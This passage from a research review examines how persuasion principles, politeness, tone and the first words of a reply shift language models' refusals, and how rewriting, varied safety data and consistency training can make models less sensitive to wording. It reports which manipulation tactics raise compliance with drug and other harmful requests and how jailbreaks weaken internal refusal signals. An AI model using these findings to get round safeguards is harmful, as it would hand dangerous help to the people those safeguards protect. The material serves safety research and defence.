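| Commitment | The request alone | The model has just answered a similar, easier request | 47% | 83% |
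| Liking | The user mentions earlier discussions of the subject | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user provides a photo of related notes | The user provides handwritten notes | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A request formatted for a computer program | The same, with a countdown to a restart | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | The subject is common in university courses | The same, and students often look for different approaches | 57% | 76% |
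| Unity | A stranger asks | A sister asks | 23% | 45% |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of those 21 increases were statistically significant. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports a much larger increase in one case, where replacing the stranger with a sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%. The article also says the odds of compliance more than doubled overall, which is a slight overstatement, since they rose from 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of 1.93. The compliance rate rose by 45% in relative terms.

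### How much praise helped

The liking prompt expressed appreciation for how clearly the model explains things, which is close to the gratitude that 0DIN recommends. It raised compliance by seven points, whereas a flattering sentence lowered compliance in the October 2025 prefix test.

The difference may come from how obvious the flattery was. Models in the 2026 experiment sometimes identified the flattery in their reasoning, in one case with the words "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a newer model detects a tactic, so they had to make their prompts subtler. For scarcity, they hid the countdown in a long list of dull technical details. Their results therefore reflect carefully disguised persuasion, and a user who openly flatters the model would probably get less compliance.

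The gain from praise also depends on what it is compared with. The control for commitment, which was the request alone, succeeded 47% of the time, while the prompt with praise succeeded 26% of the time with the same models and substances. Prompts with a famous scientist (35%), handwritten notes (31%) or a sister (45%) also did no better than the plain request. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the liking prompts also told the model that it was a chemistry student, so the compliment probably did not cause the whole gap. Even so, the comparison is relevant to a user deciding whether to add a compliment to a plain request. The pattern also resembles the prefix test's results for gpt-oss, where every added sentence lowered compliance.

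### Why the principles can't be ranked

The control rates ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of any principle. The control with the highest rate described the subject as common in university courses, which already gave the model a respectable context. It also asked how the model "would approach" the task, and *Mood Matters* found that hypothetical forms did better than commands. The context shared by the control and persuasive prompts could therefore matter more than the principle being tested.

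Each principle also had only one pair of prompts, so even 9,000 conversations per rate cannot show whether another compliment or another expert would have the same effect. Meincke and colleagues found that effects varied substantially with how they worded a principle, and they warn against reading the results as a general ranking. Commitment's large lead over praise suggests that it may work better, but a ten-point gain for authority and a seven-point gain for praise don't justify ranking authority above praise.

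The choice of substances also affects the size of the gains. The researchers deliberately picked substances that models neither always refused nor always helped with. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point gain may not apply to requests that models almost always refuse. The overall rise is a shift of about 0.41 on the z scale from signal detection theory. If the same shift applied to a request that succeeds 1% of the time, persuasion would raise the rate to about 3%. That two-point increase would still matter for a very dangerous request.

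### The preliminary study

An earlier experiment by much the same team found larger effects. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Persuasion raised average compliance from 33% to 72% across 28,000 conversations. The judge model scored each reply yes or no, and each rate in the table covers 1,000 conversations.

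| Principle | Insult: control | Insult: with the principle | Drug: control | Drug: with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
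| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Praise raised compliance with the insult request by 21 points but did not raise compliance with the drug request, because the control prompt already succeeded 99.9% of the time. That control praised human beings instead of the model, asked for a favour and introduced the request as a chemistry question. The plain drug request, which served as the control for commitment, succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Something in the friendly preamble therefore made the model comply almost every time, without any praise of the model. The cause could be politeness, since asking for a favour is an ordinary courtesy, or the label "chemistry question", which could have made the request look like schoolwork, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

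For this small model from 2024, incidental wording mattered as much as the strongest persuasion principle. Social proof shows how much the effects could vary between requests. Telling the model that 92% of other models had agreed to insult the user, instead of 8%, made little difference because the 8% control prompt already succeeded 90% of the time. On the drug request, where the control almost always failed, social proof raised the success rate by 16.5 percentage points.

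When the researchers tried three more insults and two more drugs, the average gain fell to 28 points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied by request.

In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. That comparison leaves out 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12, the control prompt always succeeded, and in the other 10, neither prompt ever did. Including these cases would reduce the average gain from about ten points to six at most. Persuasion may therefore have a large effect on a fairly narrow range of requests and little effect on the rest.

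The gain may have been smaller in the 2026 study because newer models resist persuasion better, but the requests and scoring also changed. Meincke and colleagues point out that an insult is easier to obtain than instructions for making a drug. Only testing old and new models with the same prompts could show how much of the difference comes from the models.

### Short phrases and conflicting instructions

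In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave models two conflicting but harmless instructions instead of harmful requests. For example, one instruction was to argue that remote work improves productivity and the other was to argue that it reduces it. They put a short phrase before the second instruction and recorded whether the model followed the first, the second, both or neither. They adapted this method from *Control Illusion*, in which Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used conflicting instructions to test whether models give system prompts priority over users' messages. The six models they tested did not do so reliably.

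Geng and colleagues wrote 400 phrases of 3 to 19 words, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, and made them general enough to fit any instruction. They combined the phrases with 50 pairs of instructions and used each pair in both orders, so that a model's preference for one task would not be mistaken for an effect of the phrase. They tested Kimi K2, two Qwen3 models and two Mistral models, all open-weight. A judge model labelled the replies, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 replies that the researchers checked.

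They also ran the test with no added phrase and with meaningless text of similar length. The table shows how often, on average, the five models followed only the second instruction.

| Text before the second instruction | Followed only the second instruction |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 63% |
| Claimed status, such as being the system's administrator | 62% |
| Direct commands to focus on this task | 57% |
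| Distress and urgency | 52% |
| Rapport, liking and trust | 52% |
| Fictional role play | 47% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 45% |
| Guilt and moral dilemmas | 42% |
| A legitimate context | 40% |
| Commitment and consistency | 39% |
| Appeals to virtue | 38% |
| Social proof | 26% |
| Hypotheticals | 25% |
| Meaningless text | 26% |
| No added text | 4% |

With no added text, the models usually tried to do both tasks. Meaningless text raised the rate for the second instruction from 4% to 26%, and real phrases raised it to 47% on average, so about half of the increase came from adding any text at all. Social proof and hypotheticals did no better than meaningless text. The meaningless text may have had an unusually large effect on the Qwen models, which sometimes treated it as a heading, but the real phrases had a larger effect in every model, by 12 to 28 points.

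The strategies ranked similarly across models. Direct commands came third, and urgency and rapport almost tied for fourth, well above meaningless text. However, a command to make one task the "sole focus" effectively tells the model to ignore the other. Its success is partly evidence that models follow instructions, and weaker evidence that a commanding tone affects them.

The same explanation may account for the 17-point gap between claiming status and citing an authority's support. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Telling a model about its partner's doctorate and 18 years of experience had no statistically significant effect on how far the model deferred. The model deferred more when told that it was a junior trainee and should give the senior partner's judgement significant weight. Only this second message told the model how to act on its partner's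 status.

The effectiveness of individual phrases varied far more than the strategy averages. The ten most effective phrases made models follow only the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time. The ten least effective did so less than 11% of the time, well below the average for meaningless text. Some of the least effective phrases were pleas not to abandon the user or let them down. This variation is a good reason not to judge a whole principle by one pair of prompts.

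These results show which of two instructions the models prioritised, not whether they refused. Both tasks were harmless, and the models failed to do either one in only about 1% of replies. Each phrase also came right before the last instruction, so its effect is hard to separate from the models' tendency to favour whatever comes last. When Geng and colleagues put the phrases before the first instruction, the effects were very small. They left out threats because these often triggered refusals, which would have confounded the measurement.

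That difference probably explains why urgency did well here but lowered compliance with unsafe requests in the October 2025 prefix test.

### Claimed history and real history

The principles ranked in nearly opposite orders in the two experiments. Reciprocity came first in the test of conflicting instructions but had one of the smallest effects on the drug requests. Commitment had the largest effect on the drug requests but came tenth out of 13 for conflicting instructions. Social proof also did much better with the drug requests.

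The commitment results may differ because of the prompts. Geng and colleagues used phrases claiming that the model had helped before, whereas in the drug experiment the model had answered a similar request earlier in the conversation. That answer set a precedent and also gave the model related material. The related material alone seems unlikely to explain the 83% compliance for commitment, because compliance reached only 31% with the reciprocity prompts, in which the user supplied notes on a related substance. This comparison is only a rough check, since the prompts differed in other ways too.

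A real history does not always help. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models, including the three from the drug experiment. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is refused and then asks for less. Salespeople and fundraisers use it because the smaller request looks like a concession.

Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. Each had a larger version that demanded a full ranking, presented as objective fact, with an insult for anyone who disagreed. Some conversations began with the larger request, some began with a harmless factual question on the same subject, and others went straight to the small request. Each rate below covers 600 conversations, and a reply counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed that it was.

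| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |

The technique more than doubled compliance in Claude Opus 5 and raised it in three other Anthropic models. It lowered compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no significant difference in GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. A persuasion technique that works on people can therefore raise compliance in one model and lower it in another from the same company.

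Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 points on average, whereas commitment produced a large gain in the drug experiment. The first question in Jordan's test was about a neutral fact, while the first request in the drug experiment was for the same kind of help as the second. A friendly start may help the user only if it sets a precedent for the next request. The two experiments also used very different requests, so this explanation needs a direct test.

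Jordan then tried the door-in-the-face technique on requests that models had refused in public safety tests, and no model complied significantly more. Many of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests of this kind to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models always complied with 263 of them. An explanation gives the user less than instructions would, so this is not a way around the refusal. But the result suggests that what a request asks for can matter far more than its tone or any persuasion around it.

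## Why would wording change a refusal at all?

There are three main explanations for why wording affects refusals. Models may have learned from human writing that polite requests tend to get help, safety training may have taught them to refuse mainly requests worded in certain ways, or tone may be real evidence of what a user intends. All three could be true. The evidence is strongest for the safety-training explanation, though most of it concerns grammar and vocabulary rather than politeness, capitals or hedges.

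### Habits learned from human text

In human writing, people often help when asked politely and argue when insulted. A model that learns to predict such text could likewise become more likely to help when asked politely. Training on people's ratings also tends to reward cooperation, but that would explain an effect of politeness only if raters favoured cooperation more when the user was polite.

This explanation is plausible, but researchers have mostly inferred it from how models behave. For example, *Imperative Interference* (2026) reports that the same instruction has different effects in different languages, and attributes this to the different social force that commands carry in each. A model that had learned social norms from text would behave this way, but so might a model trained on much less text in some languages than in others.

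The closest causal evidence comes from an experiment on mathematics. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in part of the training text for Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. The change raised the model's accuracy from 6% to 17% when the prompt told it to "Think duck duck goose". With "Think step by step", the retrained model scored 15%. A phrase can therefore gain its effect from the text around it in training, regardless of its meaning. "Please" could have gained an effect on compliance in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this by editing polite phrases in training data.

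Models refuse differently from people, which is a reason to doubt that they respond to wording because they copy habits from human conversation. People often explain themselves before refusing, but Li and colleagues found this in only 3% of models' refusals on average. Later training has evidently replaced some of those habits. This explanation fits the effect of rudeness better than that of courtesy. It predicts that courtesy should help, but the tests on newer models found no average gain from adding it to a neutral request.

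### Safety training on a narrow range of wording

Developers can't write a safety example for every possible wording, so a model has to generalize from the examples it sees. If most of those examples are blunt commands, the model may learn to refuse partly because a request is a blunt command.

Klerings and colleagues found that most prompts in the training data they studied end with a command. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt in the data used to train three families of open models as assistants. Commands made up 59% to 87%, depending on the model and the stage of training. Šekrst and Karlić classed about a third of their ChatGPT prompts from 2023 as commands, and just over a quarter of those from 2025. The two teams counted differently, so the comparison is rough.

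Klerings and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on safety examples with one kind of wording learns to refuse mainly requests worded that way. They trained the version of Llama 3.1 8B without chat training twice, once with no safety examples and once with safety examples written only as commands. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful reply in ten attempts.

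| Form of the request | No safety examples | Safety examples written as commands |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 85% |

The safety examples stopped every harmful command but barely affected hypotheticals. When the examples included other grammatical forms, the success rate for hypotheticals fell to 8%, so the narrow data caused most of that weakness. But the narrow data can't explain the whole pattern, because hypotheticals already succeeded far more often than commands in the model with no safety examples.

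Models can also learn to refuse requests that contain particular words and phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that false refusals became less common as the researchers reworded harmless requests to be less like the harmful ones used in safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* adds that stock phrases in the training replies make false refusals more common, even when the phrases are neutral and unrelated to safety.

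A single word can have a large effect on refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one alarming but unrelated word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that eight open models had all answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless requests that the models had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most two.

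These effects don't follow human intuition very well. Zhang and colleagues also chose 24 words of six types that they expected to reassure a model, including words suggesting education or authorization, but none of the types reliably lowered refusals. The effects also depend on more than style. When the most alarming words caused refusals of plainly harmless prompts, almost all of the replies treated the added word as part of the request, so the models may have been refusing a different request from the one the researchers had in mind.

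Standard safety tests can hide this kind of weakness. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, contain far more openly incriminating language than real bad actors would use. A model that has learned to refuse such language could score well on these tests and still fail to recognize the same intent in ordinary words.

### Tone as evidence about the user

Some sensitivity to tone may be reasonable. Many questions are harmless from most people but worrying from a few, and tone can help a model tell which kind of person is asking. If someone asks in a desperate tone how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, the model has a reason to respond with concern and support instead of just a number.

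Bayes' rule shows how much a hostile tone should count as evidence of harmful intent. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask an ambiguous question intend harm, and that a hostile tone is three times as common among them as among everyone else. A hostile tone then raises the probability of harmful intent from 1% to about 3%. That could justify a more careful answer, but about 97% of the people who write in a hostile tone would still intend no harm.

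Wording is a much weaker reason to change a refusal when the request would be dangerous whoever made it. Instructions for making a weapon are just as useful to an attacker who says "please", so courtesy shouldn't make a model provide them. Tone is also easy to fake. If attackers learn that polite requests succeed more often, they will write politely, and politeness will stop being evidence of good intentions. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, accept that a model can reasonably treat a question differently from an assertion, but they found that refusals only partly returned when the rest of the message endorsed the harmful claim.

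Experiments on wording can't show whether sensitivity to tone is useful in practice. The experimenter writes each request in every tone, so tone carries no information about intent in the test, even if it does among real users. To measure how useful the sensitivity is, researchers would need real conversations and some independent evidence of what the users wanted.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

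Researchers can also study an open model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They can compare the average activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern that signals harm. They can find a signal of refusal in a similar way, by comparing requests the model refuses with ones it answers.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that language models have separate internal signals for harm and refusal. The harm signal is clearest at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal just before the reply begins. The researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes, but strengthening the refusal signal usually didn't, even though it made the models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use.

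A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal largely intact. A detector that used the harm signal inside a Qwen2 model was 75% accurate on prompts containing persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. However, the researchers identified refusals by their stock phrases. In reply to a reader's question, they accepted that the refusal signal may mostly produce such phrases rather than represent a decision to decline.

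Klerings and colleagues found a similar separation for grammar. Using a model's activations, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests about 70% of the time, whatever the grammatical form, while attack success rates varied widely between forms. Guessing would be right half the time, so the signal was stable but not especially clear. They also found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful question and hypothetical it had previously answered, along with about half of the harmless ones. Strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of the harmful requests.

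Safety prompts, which instruct a model to behave safely, also seem to work mainly by making refusal more likely. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested three such prompts on eight small chat models, using 100 pairs of questions that shared a verb, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. The models' activations already separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation, but it moved the activations for both kinds of question towards refusal.

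Whether a safety prompt helps depends on the model. With Llama 2's standard safety prompt, Orca 2's compliance with harmful questions fell from 54% to 2%, while its false refusals rose from 0% to 4%. Llama 2 already refused all the harmful questions, so the prompt only raised its false refusals, from 4% to 21%. This agrees with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts change a model's bias more than its sensitivity.

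The link between harm and refusal also depends on the subject. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of harm in three open models. They removed the part of the harm signal that the categories share, then strengthened the rest of each category's signal while the models processed harmless requests. For some categories, such as hate and adult content, this made the models classify many harmless requests as harmful. The categories ranked in much the same order on this measure in all three models, but the signals that caused refusals varied more between models.

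A stronger judgement of harm doesn't always produce more refusals. In Qwen2.5 7B, the signal for hate, harassment and violence added 60.6 percentage points to the share of harmless requests judged harmful, but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The signal for illegal activity added just 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. The same change in wording might therefore affect requests about drugs and requests about fraud differently, which is a reason to be careful with wording experiments that cover a single subject.

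Jailbreaks also affect these signals in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that giving a model a false persona weakened the refusal signal, rewriting the request weakened the harm signal, and disguising it as computer code weakened both. The harm signal returned while the models were writing their harmful answers, too late to prevent those answers. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that in role-play attacks, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but faded where the answer begins.

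Successful jailbreaks probably have no single internal cause. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods, then trained classifiers to predict success from the activations of five models. The classifiers were at least 70% accurate on methods included in their training but often did worse than guessing on methods left out of it. We may therefore learn little about courtesy, capitals or hedges from findings about role play or disguised requests. None of these activation studies tested courtesy, capitals or hedges on their own.

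### The first words of a reply

Each piece of a model's reply affects what comes next, so a reply that starts with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal. Wang and colleagues measured this by supplying the first words of Olmo 3 7B's replies and letting the model write the rest. They used the base model, which has not had chat training, and gave it 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar.

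| Opening of the reply | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 56% | 6% |
| An apology | 99% | 89% |
| "Sure" | 18% | 4% |

The apology made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless questions about stopping a computer program. In signal detection terms, the openings mainly changed the model's bias, which was 0.7 with no opening, −1.9 after an apology and 1.4 after "Sure". They also reduced its sensitivity, from 1.8 with no opening to 1.3 after an apology and 0.9 after "Sure".

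Spacing could also affect refusals. When replies began with "Okay", Olmo refused 38% of unsafe requests if a space came before the word and 82% if a paragraph break did. Wang and colleagues trace this kind of effect to the types of document in which each opening appears during training. The opening with the paragraph break lowered refusals in two Qwen models, whereas the apology and "Sure" each had a similar effect in all three models.

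This suggests that a user's wording could affect refusals by making some openings more likely than others. Suppose a model starts 90% of its replies to a harmful request with an apology and 10% with "Sure". At the refusal rates in the table, it would refuse 91% of the time. If eager wording raised the share of "Sure" to 20%, refusals would fall to 83%. The real effect could be smaller, since a chat model that produces "Sure" itself may already be more likely to give a safe answer than one whose "Sure" was supplied. Wang and colleagues supplied the openings, so their results don't show whether a user's courtesy changes which opening a model produces.

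### Why borderline requests change most

A simple threshold model can explain why the same wording might have a large effect on one request and almost none on another. Suppose that each request has a score that combines its content, its wording and some random variation, and that the model complies when the score passes a threshold. The log-odds of compliance measure how far the request usually is from that threshold:

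log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of compliance. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, and negative when the model refuses more often than it complies. If a wording always adds 0.7 to the log-odds, it roughly doubles the odds of compliance, because e^0.7 is about 2. The table shows the effect on requests with different starting compliance rates.

| Compliance with neutral wording | Compliance with the new wording | Change in percentage points |
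|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.1 |
| 2% | 4% | +2 |
| 10% | 18% | +8 |
| 50% | 67% | +17 |
| 90% | 95% | +5 |

Wording that nudges a model slightly towards answering changes many replies to borderline requests, because these often fall just short of the threshold for an answer. It rarely changes replies to clearly dangerous requests, which usually fall far short.

Experimenters often choose borderline requests, as Meincke and colleagues did with their substances, so they find larger effects of wording than they would with the most dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues tested their ranking of words on prompts that models refused about half the time. The same shift is harder to detect at low rates. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 50% to 67% takes about 130 replies per wording, while detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140.

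Some evidence supports treating content and wording as separate contributions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that refusals in the small open models tested depended mainly on whether a request was harmful, and less on alarming vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found that a word's effect on refusals was fairly predictable across borderline prompts. In Qwen3.5 4B, their ranking of 40 words correlated at 0.92 with the words' actual effects on new prompts.

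The threshold model would be wrong if the same wording shifted the log-odds of compliance by very different amounts at different starting rates. For example, a wording that raises compliance with one request from 50% to 67% should not raise compliance with another from 2% to 19%. The model would also fail if a wording reliably increased compliance with some requests and reduced it with others. Testing this requires many replies to each request, because averages across requests can mislead. If an average of 2% came from a few requests with a 50% chance of compliance and many with none, the same wording would raise it to only 2.7%. The experimenter should also remeasure the starting rates after choosing the requests, since some will have looked borderline or hopeless only by chance.

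Some results suggest that the same wording does not shift refusal by a fixed amount in every prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the effect of one part of a role-play prompt depended on which other parts were present. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by their effect on Qwen3.5 4B's internal refusal signal. The ranking for plainly harmless prompts correlated at only 0.32 with the ranking for harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse.

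Gemma 2 2B's results provide another test. The model complied with none of 100 harmful requests phrased as commands, but with 24 of 100 phrased as hypotheticals. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 3%, which a log-odds shift of 0.7 would raise to only 6%. The hypothetical form must therefore have shifted the log-odds by at least 2.3. For harmless requests on similar subjects, compliance rose from 75% to 92%, a shift of only 1.3. With 100 requests of each kind, however, the difference between the two shifts could be due to chance.

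## How can a model be made less sensitive to wording?

A developer can rewrite a request before the model receives it, train the model to make the same decision however the request is worded, or check the reply before the user sees it. Each method can reduce harmful replies. Researchers have tested only the rewriting method on polite and flattering requests. They have tested the others mostly on role play, other jailbreaks and unusual formats, so how well those methods work when the tone changes is partly a guess.

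### Rewriting the request

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite restyled requests in neutral wording and gave only the rewritten versions to the model being tested. On HarmBench, this lowered the attack success rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for the original requests. Rates fell for all 16 models on all three collections. The table shows the averages.

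| Collection | Original requests | Restyled requests | Restyled, then neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 5.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |

In the restyled rates, a request counts as a success if any of eleven styles works, and it is unclear whether the neutralised rates are calculated the same way. If they are, rewriting removed most of the advantage of having eleven styles to try. If each request had only one neutralised version, the neutralised rate on HarmBench should be compared with the average for a single style, about 7%, and by that comparison rewriting didn't help.

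Panda and Rai argue that the fall is causal evidence that style itself, not paraphrasing, drives much of the jailbreaks' success. The JailbreakHub results are a good reason to doubt this. Removing only the added tone should have returned the success rate to roughly where it started. But for Llama 3.3 70B, the original requests succeeded 59.6% of the time and the neutralised ones 14.6%, so GPT-4.1 probably removed more than style. It may have cut role play or other framing from the original jailbreaks, or softened the harmful request. Panda and Rai describe the step as removing manipulative framing as well as style. Removing both could make the step a better defence, but it makes the experiment a poor test of the effect of tone.

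A better test would have GPT-4.1 paraphrase each restyled request twice, once keeping the tone and once removing it, with people checking that neither version changes what is being requested. It would also use requests restyled by people, because GPT-4.1 restyled the requests in this experiment and may be unusually good at undoing its own changes.

Rewriting every message with a second model costs money and delays the reply. It can also remove information the user wanted the model to have. For example, someone who pastes in an angry letter and asks for a calmer version needs the model to see the angry wording. Panda and Rai report only attack success rates, so their results don't show how often rewriting spoils a harmless request.

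They also acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker could put the persuasion into the content of the request, for instance by giving a false reason for asking. A rewriter that preserves meaning should keep that reason.

### Safety examples in more kinds of wording

Changing the training data avoids the extra step. As the previous section described, when Klerings and colleagues trained a small Llama model on safety examples in mixed grammatical forms instead of only commands, it refused harmful hypotheticals far more often.

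However, the mixed examples also raised the success rate of harmful requests written as plain commands from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the mixed set contained fewer safety examples written as commands, while most of the harmless training data still consisted of commands for the model to obey. A developer could probably avoid much of this increase by adding safety examples in new forms without removing any written as commands.

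The benefits still outweighed the drawbacks overall. The average attack success rate across the eight grammatical forms fell from 41% to 12%, and the rate for an attacker who always picked the most successful form would have fallen from 85% to 23%. Scores on general tests hardly changed. But the researchers present the experiment mainly as evidence about the cause of the weakness, since any set of training data will be unbalanced in some way that its makers haven't noticed. For example, a model trained on every grammatical form could still be sensitive to flattery.

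In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were all harmless requests for one format, such as a poem or a legal document. Afterwards, the models were more likely to comply with harmful requests for that format. After training on 10,000 requests for poems, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose by 39 percentage points on harmful requests for poems.

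Adding 50 ordinary safety examples to the training data limited the rise to 17 points. When Xiao and colleagues rewrote those examples as requests for poems, the rate finished 1.5 points below its starting point, and the model improved almost as much at writing harmless poems. Matching the safety examples to the fine-tuning data mattered far less when that data was already varied. On one general collection of instructions, ordinary safety examples lowered the same model's rate by 3.7 points and matched ones lowered it by 4.5.

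A company that fine-tunes a model on courteous customer-service conversations might make it similarly vulnerable to polite requests, and a few dozen politely worded safety examples might fix this. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility. The result for poems may not carry over, because asking for a poem changes what the model has to produce and adding "please" doesn't.

### Consistency training

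Training on varied examples requires the developer to write, or at least approve, a suitable reply to each. Consistency training uses the model's own replies instead. The developer pairs a plain request with a reworded one, then trains the model to respond to the reworded request as it already responds to the plain one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests from HarmBench and several jailbreak versions of each, including role play and requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then compared two training methods. The first trained the model to answer the jailbreak with the refusal it had given to the plain request. The second, without training on the reply,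 trained the model's activations on the jailbreak to match its activations on the plain request, over the text shared by the ends of both prompts.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests in jailbreak form. XSTest and the part of WildJailbreak used here contain harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest: answered | WildJailbreak: answered |
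|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching replies | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Matching replies stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. WildguardTest and WildJailbreak are the fairest pair for calculating sensitivity (d′) and bias because both use jailbreak-like wording. On this pair, d′ was 2.1 before training and 2.0 afterwards, while bias fell from 1.0 to −0.4, so the model refused much more readily but was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Matching activations stopped fewer attacks but gave a slightly higher d′ of 2.4. These values are rough because the harmless set had only 105 requests, and the model refused only about two of them before training.

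The choice of examples probably explains much of this, because every pair taught the model to turn an answer into a refusal and none taught it to keep answering harmless requests that are worded suspiciously. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such harmless requests to the training data would help, and they note that milder settings caused fewer false refusals. The trade-off was also smaller for Gemma 3 27B, where matching replies lowered the ClearHarm rate from 76.4% to 11.0% and left the share of XSTest questions answered unchanged at 93.0%.

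A newer version of the method has the model learn from its own attempts. In the older version, the model copies a fixed set of refusals, which it may partly memorize. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write a reply to the jailbreak, then gave a frozen copy of the original model the plain request and calculated how likely that copy would have been to write the same reply. For each token, the training signal is

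δ = log p(token | jailbreak) − log q(token | plain request)

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a token, and q is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it, both given the reply so far. Training makes a token less likely when δ is positive and more likely when it is negative. Suppose the model opens its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure" 60% of the time, while the frozen copy would open its reply to the plain request with "Sure" only 1% of the time. Then δ is ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1, so training strongly reduces the probability of "Sure". If the probabilities for "Sorry" are 30% and 90%, δ is about −1.1, and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

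Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, the older and newer training methods worked about equally well, with attacks succeeding 0% to 4% of the time, compared with 32% to 38% for models without the training. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever it drew a harmful reply. This is a harder test because the attacking model can search for any weakness left by the training.

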